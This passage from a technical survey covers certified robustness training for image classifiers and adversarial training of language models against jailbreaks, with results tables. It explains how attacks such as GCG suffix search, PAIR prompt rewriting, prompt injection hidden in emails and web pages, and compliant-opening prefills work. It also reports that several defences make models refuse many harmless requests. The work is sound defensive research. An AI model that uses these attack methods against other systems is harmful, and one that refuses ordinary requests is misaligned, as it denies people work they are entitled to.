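IBP is the loosest bound, yet it came first in five of the six comparisons in the paper. If one bound is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every example that the looser one certifies at the same parameters. Some parameters must therefore let the tighter bound do at least as well as the looser one, so when it does worse, training must have failed to find them.

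Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, suppose a unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. For any $w$ between $-1$ and 1, its lowest output is 1, which IBP finds exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when $w\le0$. Once $w$ is positive, CROWN switches to its other lower line and gives $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0. The gradient just before the jump is zero, so it does not reflect the coming drop.

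The second cause is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the first layer's weights. The IBP bound is piecewise linear in these weights. DeepZ and CROWN divide by $u-l$ at every ReLU that can switch, and later layers combine the resulting fractions. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions may have many local optima, where gradient descent can get stuck. But the degree is a worst case and does not show how rugged the loss is in practice.

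A controlled experiment supports the first explanation. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP on MNIST by widening the interval before every ReLU. One version added a constant amount at each end. Others added a smaller amount that jumped as the end of the interval moved, so their bounds were tighter but discontinuous. Certified accuracy was 80.0% with a constant amount of 1, 81.8% for the version with the fewest jumps, and 57.0% for the one with the most. A few jumps therefore did no harm, but many outweighed the benefit of a tighter bound. The constant version also got worse as the intervals widened, so tightness helps when the other properties stay the same.

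The causes are harder to separate in existing relaxations. When Jovanović and colleagues modified them to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, the changes often made another property worse, and none of the modified bounds did better than IBP.

### Combining an attack with a bound

Another way to reduce the overestimate is to keep IBP but apply it to a smaller region. Müller and colleagues call their version SABR. It runs an attack, which returns $x_{\mathrm{att}}$, and then places a small box of radius $\tau=\lambda\epsilon$ as close to that point as it can without leaving $U(x)$:

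$$\ell_{\mathrm{SABR}}=\overline\ell\ \text{computed on the box of radius }\tau\text{ around }\ \Pi_{\epsilon-\tau}(x_{\mathrm{att}}).$$

Here $\Pi_{\epsilon-\tau}$ projects onto the box of radius $\epsilon-\tau$ around $x$. For a pixel with value 0.5, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=0.4$ and an attack that moves it to 0.6, the small box runs from 0.52 to 0.60. In the network whose ReLUs cancel, setting $\lambda=0.4$ reduces the interval from $[-0.5,\,1.5]$ to $[0.1,\,0.9]$.

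De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, instead mix the attack and the bound directly. Let $\ell_{\mathrm{att}}$ be the loss at $x_{\mathrm{att}}$ and $\overline\ell$ the IBP loss on the whole of $U(x)$. For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they define three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{CC-IBP}}&=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{(1-\alpha)M_j(x_{\mathrm{att}})+\alpha\overline M_j}\Big),\\
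\ell_{\text{MTL-IBP}}&=(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{att}}+\alpha\,\overline\ell,\\
\ell_{\text{Exp-IBP}}&=\ell_{\mathrm{att}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\overline\ell^{\,\alpha}.
\end{aligned}$$

All three mixtures equal the attack's loss at $\alpha=0$ and the IBP loss at $\alpha=1$. With two classes, suppose the margin is 1 at the attacked point and IBP can only prove that it is at least $-1$. Then the attack's loss $\ell_{\mathrm{att}}$ is 0.31 and the IBP loss $\overline\ell$ is 1.31, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the three mixtures are 0.69, 0.81 and 0.64.

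These mixtures, like the SABR loss, can lie above or below the true maximum. A small training loss therefore no longer proves robustness, even on the training examples, and a verifier has to do so after training. The best weight $\alpha$ on the bound depends on $\epsilon$. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy on original images at about $\alpha=0.01$ for $\epsilon=2/255$ and $\alpha=0.5$ for $\epsilon=8/255$. They suggest that larger perturbations need more weight on the bound because verifiers are less effective on them.

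They also tested whether the best mixture is the one closest to the worst-case loss. For 100 held-out images, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each lead to get an upper bound on that loss. At $2/255$, the best-performing networks were trained with losses above this bound, and therefore above the true maximum. At $8/255$, they were trained with losses below the bound. So a more accurate estimate of the inner maximum does not necessarily produce a better network.

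### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified networks are hard to compare because each method can trade accuracy on original images for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same tuning budget and looked for networks that no other setting of the method beat on both measures. The table shows one such CIFAR-10 network for each method and $\epsilon$, with accuracy in percent. The version of CROWN-IBP used here can shift towards IBP during training.

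| Training | $2/255$: original images | $2/255$: certified | $8/255$: original images | $8/255$: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |

At $2/255$, adding an attack to the loss raises both certified accuracy and accuracy on original images by eight points or more over IBP alone. At $8/255$, IBP certifies as many images as the newer methods, which improve only the accuracy on original images. Better tuning also narrowed some of the gaps between methods. The best earlier certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at $2/255$ was 57.1%, with 67.6% accuracy on original images.

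*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports accuracy under AutoAttack for the same networks. Its method, CC-Dist, trains with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty that keeps the network's last hidden layer close to that of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are averages over six training runs. The teachers' figures come from single networks, and their certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images.

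| $\epsilon$ | Training | Original images (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2/255$ | PGD (teacher) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| $2/255$ | CC-IBP | 79.8 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| $2/255$ | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| $8/255$ | PGD (teacher) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| $8/255$ | CC-IBP | 54.1 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| $8/255$ | CC-Dist | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For CC-Dist at $8/255$, they are 1.3 points apart, so little uncertainty remains. For the teachers, the gap is so wide that the columns barely narrow down the true value. The verifier stopped after 600 seconds per image, usually without finding a proof or a counterexample, so the teachers' low certified accuracy does not mean that they are easy to fool.

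Much of the certified accuracy at $2/255$ depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with the published settings for MTL-IBP. CROWN alone certified 50.1% of the test images, and the accuracy under attack was 68.8%. The original paper reported 63.2% certified accuracy for these settings, using branch and bound. More precise verification can take longer than training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* estimates that the CC-Dist network at $2/255$ takes about 30 hours to verify on one graphics processor, compared with four and a half hours to train.

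The highest certified accuracy in that paper's comparison at $8/255$ is 40.4%, achieved by a different architecture, SortNet, which has 54.8% accuracy on original images. SortNet is designed so that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. The true class's lead over another class can therefore shrink by at most $2\epsilon$, so an image is certainly robust if the true class leads every other class by more than that. The leading network trained only against attacks had 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, although it was much larger.

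All the certified accuracies above are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because both 2026 papers followed the field's custom of tuning on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning, the results at $2/255$ were worse for every method. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. The proofs for individual test images remain valid.

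### The price of a proof

CC-Dist and its teachers have the same architecture, so comparing them shows how much accuracy is lost when certified training overestimates the inner maximum. At $2/255$, CC-Dist is 6.6 points less accurate than its teacher on original images and 2.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack, but the verifier can prove robustness for almost two thirds of the test images. At $8/255$, the loss is 23 points on original images and 5.2 under AutoAttack, and the verifier can prove robustness for about a third.

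A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only within $U(x)$. For perturbations as small as $2/255$, the trade-off may be worthwhile if an attacker with unlimited time is a realistic threat. At $8/255$, a trainer who expects only attacks like the known ones would do better with adversarial training.

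## How is the inner maximisation posed for language models?

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its response one token at a time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get an answer by rewording a request or adding text to it. Such an attack is a jailbreak, and training against jailbreaks has the same min-max form as training against changes to images. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $U(x)$ the prompts that an attacker may send instead, and $h(x,y)$ a function that is 1 if the response $y$ helps with the request and 0 if it does not. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the objective as

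$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{x'\in U(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\,h(x,y).$$

The attacker maximises the probability that the model helps with the request when given $x'$. This probability replaces the zero-one loss, but it can take any value between 0 and 1 because the model samples its response at random.

### Perturbation sets for text

The simplest attacker replaces up to $k$ tokens of the prompt, so the permitted prompts form an $\ell_0$ neighbourhood in which each coordinate takes one of finitely many values. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) instead limits the edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions. Another attacker only appends a suffix of $k$ tokens to the prompt, so the permitted set is $U(x)=x\oplus\mathcal V^k$, where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins two sequences. These sets are finite but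 enormous. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{16}$ ways to replace three tokens of a 20-token prompt, and more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

An attacker may also reword the whole request. No formula defines the set of valid rewordings, because someone has to judge whether the new prompt still asks for the same thing.

For images, $U(x)$ must be small enough that every image in it has the same true label. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for jailbreaks, arguing that a model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. But a model that refused every request would minimise the objective above and be useless, so trainers add a second loss that rewards good answers to ordinary requests.

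### One response in place of many

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all harmful responses, and estimating the total by sampling takes many runs of the model for each candidate prompt. Most methods therefore fix one harmful response $\hat y$ per request and let the attack maximise its log probability,

$$\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')=\sum_t\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x',\hat y_{<t}).$$

If the attack returns $x^*$, the trainer takes a step to reduce

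$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{safe}}\mid x^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x^*),$$

where $y_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is a fixed refusal.

The probability of $\hat y$ is only one term in the total probability of a harmful response. Even an exact search for the prompt that maximises the probability of $\hat y$ therefore gives a lower bound on the true maximum, and it may choose the wrong prompt. Suppose one prompt gives $\hat y$ a probability of 0.01 and all other harmful responses a combined 0.01, while a second gives $\hat y$ 0.001 and the others a combined 0.9. The search picks the first prompt, which produces a harmful response 2% of the time, even though the second produces one 90% of the time.

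### Searching over tokens

The network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to this vector, but a step along the gradient almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on each candidate to find the one that works best.

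R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) runs this search during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 forward and backward passes per adversarial example for R2D2 and 20 for their own method, which perturbs embeddings. One update of a seven-billion-parameter model took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method. R2D2 used batches four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example.

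Searching for shorter suffixes takes less compute. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues, from theory and from tests on five models, that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$. Up to a constant factor, training on ten-token suffixes would then defend against 100-token suffixes.

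Discrete search has since worked on a larger model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) defended the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. For each training example, another language model wrote and refined injections, and the trainer used the strongest of 240. On a benchmark of agent tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against this defence and 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence, which trains on injections from a fixed template. The test used a different attack from the one in training. The defended model did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

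Part of the gain came from a change to the outer loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, which training should remove. Chen and colleagues instead compare the trained model with the undefended one on the same input without the injection. Across three attacks, training on stronger injections reduced success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced them by further factors of 2.4 to 4.6.

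These searches all return prompts that an attacker could send, so for a given target the value they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

### Perturbing embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, replaces the set of prompts with a ball around the embedding $E(x_i)$ of each token:

$$U_{\mathrm{emb}}(x)=\big\{\big(E(x_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(x_n)+\delta_n\big):\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i\big\}.$$

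PGD can search this set directly. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps, with $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

Small balls of this kind don't contain the discrete attacks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that in BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, even the two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, while the paper's perturbations were at most 0.002. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a one-step attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ never moved an embedding far enough to make a different token the nearest one. The balls also exclude suffixes, because they don't allow extra tokens.

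The balls contain vectors that no text produces and can exclude the embeddings of real replacement tokens, so the maximum over $U_{\mathrm{emb}}(x)$ can be higher or lower than the maximum over real prompts. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, its two possible replacements are at $-1$ and 1, and $\epsilon=0.1$. If the loss at $e$ is $0.2+e^2$, the highest loss is 0.21 in the ball and 1.2 at a real token. If the loss is instead $0.2+\sin^2(5\pi e)$, the highest loss is 1.2 in the ball and 0.2 at a real token.

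*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes methods for text classifiers that let a word's embedding move anywhere in the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings. This larger set contains every synonym's embedding, so the exact maximum loss over it is an upper bound on the maximum over synonym substitutions, though PGD may not find the hull's maximum.

Hu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to infinity and limit only the number of attack steps. The set of allowed perturbations then includes every possible token replacement, but the exact maximum loss over this set is probably too high to be useful, since few models could resist arbitrary embeddings. Their objective is in effect the loss that a particular attack finds, as in Fiez and colleagues' formulation.

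Although the sets barely overlap, training on perturbed embeddings makes models more robust to discrete attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the same way but without perturbations, its robustness did not improve. Among versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that it comes from only four models.

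Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model. A linear transformer sees $N$ solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. In training, the adversary moves the embedded examples by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, it moves the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$. Under assumptions on the starting weights, and with an upper bound in place of the worst-case training loss, they prove that the robust test loss is at most of order

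$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+1.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If they all equal $\sigma$, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to $\sigma$ halves the first term. But training with a different $\epsilon$ can also change the matrix, and the last term does not shrink. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't explain how robustness in small balls carries over to tokens outside them.

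Fu and Wang's experiments show that CAT can make a model much less useful. After they trained Mistral-7B with CAT for about 16 minutes, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, fell from 56.0% to 12.2%. But the model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary requests also fell, from 91.0% to 15.8%.

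Adding a penalty on the spread of the singular values gave a win rate of 29.1% with similar robustness. In that run, Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss only a fifth of the weight, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference on the two models where they tried it. The lower weight may explain the improvement.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of hidden layers. Let $f_\theta$ compute the activations at some layer, and let $g_\theta$ turn them into probabilities for responses. For one layer, the inner problem is

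$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\log g_\theta\big(\hat y\mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big).$$

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted adversary, which perturbs activations at four layers at once to make a particular harmful response more likely. The earlier *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses an untargeted adversary, which only makes the desired response less likely.

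A jailbreak lies in this set only if its activations are within $\epsilon$ of those of the original request. Hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so a ball there may cover many wordings of the same request. But it may miss some jailbreaks, and it also contains activations that no prompt produces. The maximum over the ball is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the maximum over real prompts.

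Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with both latent and embedding perturbations, using nine times the computation of ordinary refusal training. They did not use the PAIR or GCG attacks in training. PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone, and GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 61.3%, compared with 63.9%.

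### Combining rewordings and embeddings

*MixAT* (2025) places the embedding ball around reworded requests. If $R(x)$ is a set of rewordings, its perturbation set is

$$U_{\mathrm{mix}}(x)=\big\{E(x')+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\big\}.$$

Setting $\delta=0$ gives the rewordings themselves, so the exact maximum would be an upper bound on the loss for an attacker limited to $R(x)$, though not for one who adds a suffix. But MixAT picks a rewording at random and perturbs it with a few gradient steps, so the value it finds is not a guaranteed bound.

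The table compares training methods on Qwen2.5-14B. The attack columns give success rates in percent. The seven tests in the fifth column include the plain request. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered on a test for excessive refusals.

| Training | Cost (US dollars) | PAIR | GCG | At least one of seven tests | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
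| No adversarial training | – | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| CAT | 57 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| LAT | 11 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| Rewordings only | 25 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| MixAT | 30 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 243 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 46.8 |

CAT protected the model against GCG but hardly against PAIR, and training on rewordings alone did little against GCG. MixAT protected the model against both attacks without using either in training, but the model then refused most of the harmless requests. Each success rate comes from only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

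Updating the attacks as the model changed also made it more robust. When MixAT trained Llama-3-8B on adversarial examples made once, for the original model, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25.0% when it made new examples during training.

Hu and colleagues broke these defences with a newer attack that uses a diffusion language model to write varied, natural-sounding requests. Such a model can generate prompts to fit a given response. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests after training with CAT and on 75% after training with MixAT with GCG. They blame the training data more than the inner search, because searching near a few hundred prompts misses most of the ways people can phrase a request.

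The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to 1,600 prompts from the diffusion model. It reduced the success rate to 14%, but this does not show robustness to a new attack, since the same technique generated the training prompts and the test attack. The embedding perturbations were still necessary. When Llama-3-8B was trained without them, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with none when they were included.

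### After the first few tokens

A model can learn to begin with a refusal without learning to stop once it has begun to comply. Suppose it refuses 99% of attacked requests but always continues a response that starts by complying. An ordinary test would show a 1% failure rate, but an attacker who can write the first few words of the response would succeed every time.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that training on fixed responses does not ensure that a model returns to a refusal after a helpful opening, because the loss depends only on the model's probabilities along those responses. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even though, after some helpful opening, one always returns to a refusal and the other never does. The proof assumes that the probabilities after different openings can vary independently. In a real network these probabilities depend on shared parameters,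 so training on refusals may still help after openings that are not in the training responses, though the loss does not guarantee it.

Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation, samples a response $y$ from the model under attack and compares the model at each position with a frozen copy that sees the original request:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),\qquad y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x').$$

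The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is large when the attacked model gives high probability to a next token to which the frozen copy gives low probability. The trainer applies this loss to responses that a judge rates as harmful, so the model learns how to continue from openings it actually produces. Like TRADES, the method penalises differences between the outputs for the original and the perturbed input.

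Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave models the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let them continue. Qwen2.5-14B refused or changed course more often after self-distillation than after DAT at every opening length they tried. Self-distillation also led to a lower overall attack success rate than DAT on two models, but it still made them refuse too many harmless requests.

### Text classifiers that only look robust

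Attacks on text classifiers usually replace words one at a time and check how much each change lowers the probability of the correct class. An extremely confident classifier can defeat this search, just as it can make the gradient vanish in an attack on images. Suppose there are two classes and a replacement lowers the margin between their scores from 3 to 2. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so the attacker can see that the change helps. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 leaves its predicted labels the same, but the margins become 300 and 200, and a computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attacker then can't tell which words to replace.

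*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested this on DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in percent under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. For the last column, the attacker rescaled the model's scores so that its confidence matched its accuracy on held-out reviews, then searched for adversarial examples and tried them on the original model.

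| Model | Original reviews | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | – |
| The same model with scores scaled up | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2 | 19.9 | – |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised gradients | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

The paper attributes the last two models' extreme confidence, which was unintended, to a step in both training methods that scales every gradient to length 1. Without recalibration, these models would have seemed about three times as robust as the ordinary model.

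Extremely low confidence can also hide errors because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Matching confidence to accuracy did not reliably fix this, but choosing the scale that made the attack most successful largely did.

Dividing the scores by 200 during training gave a smaller gain. With this division, the network has to push its scores further apart to reach a low loss, which makes the predicted label harder to change. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% without the division, and accuracy on original reviews fell by one point.
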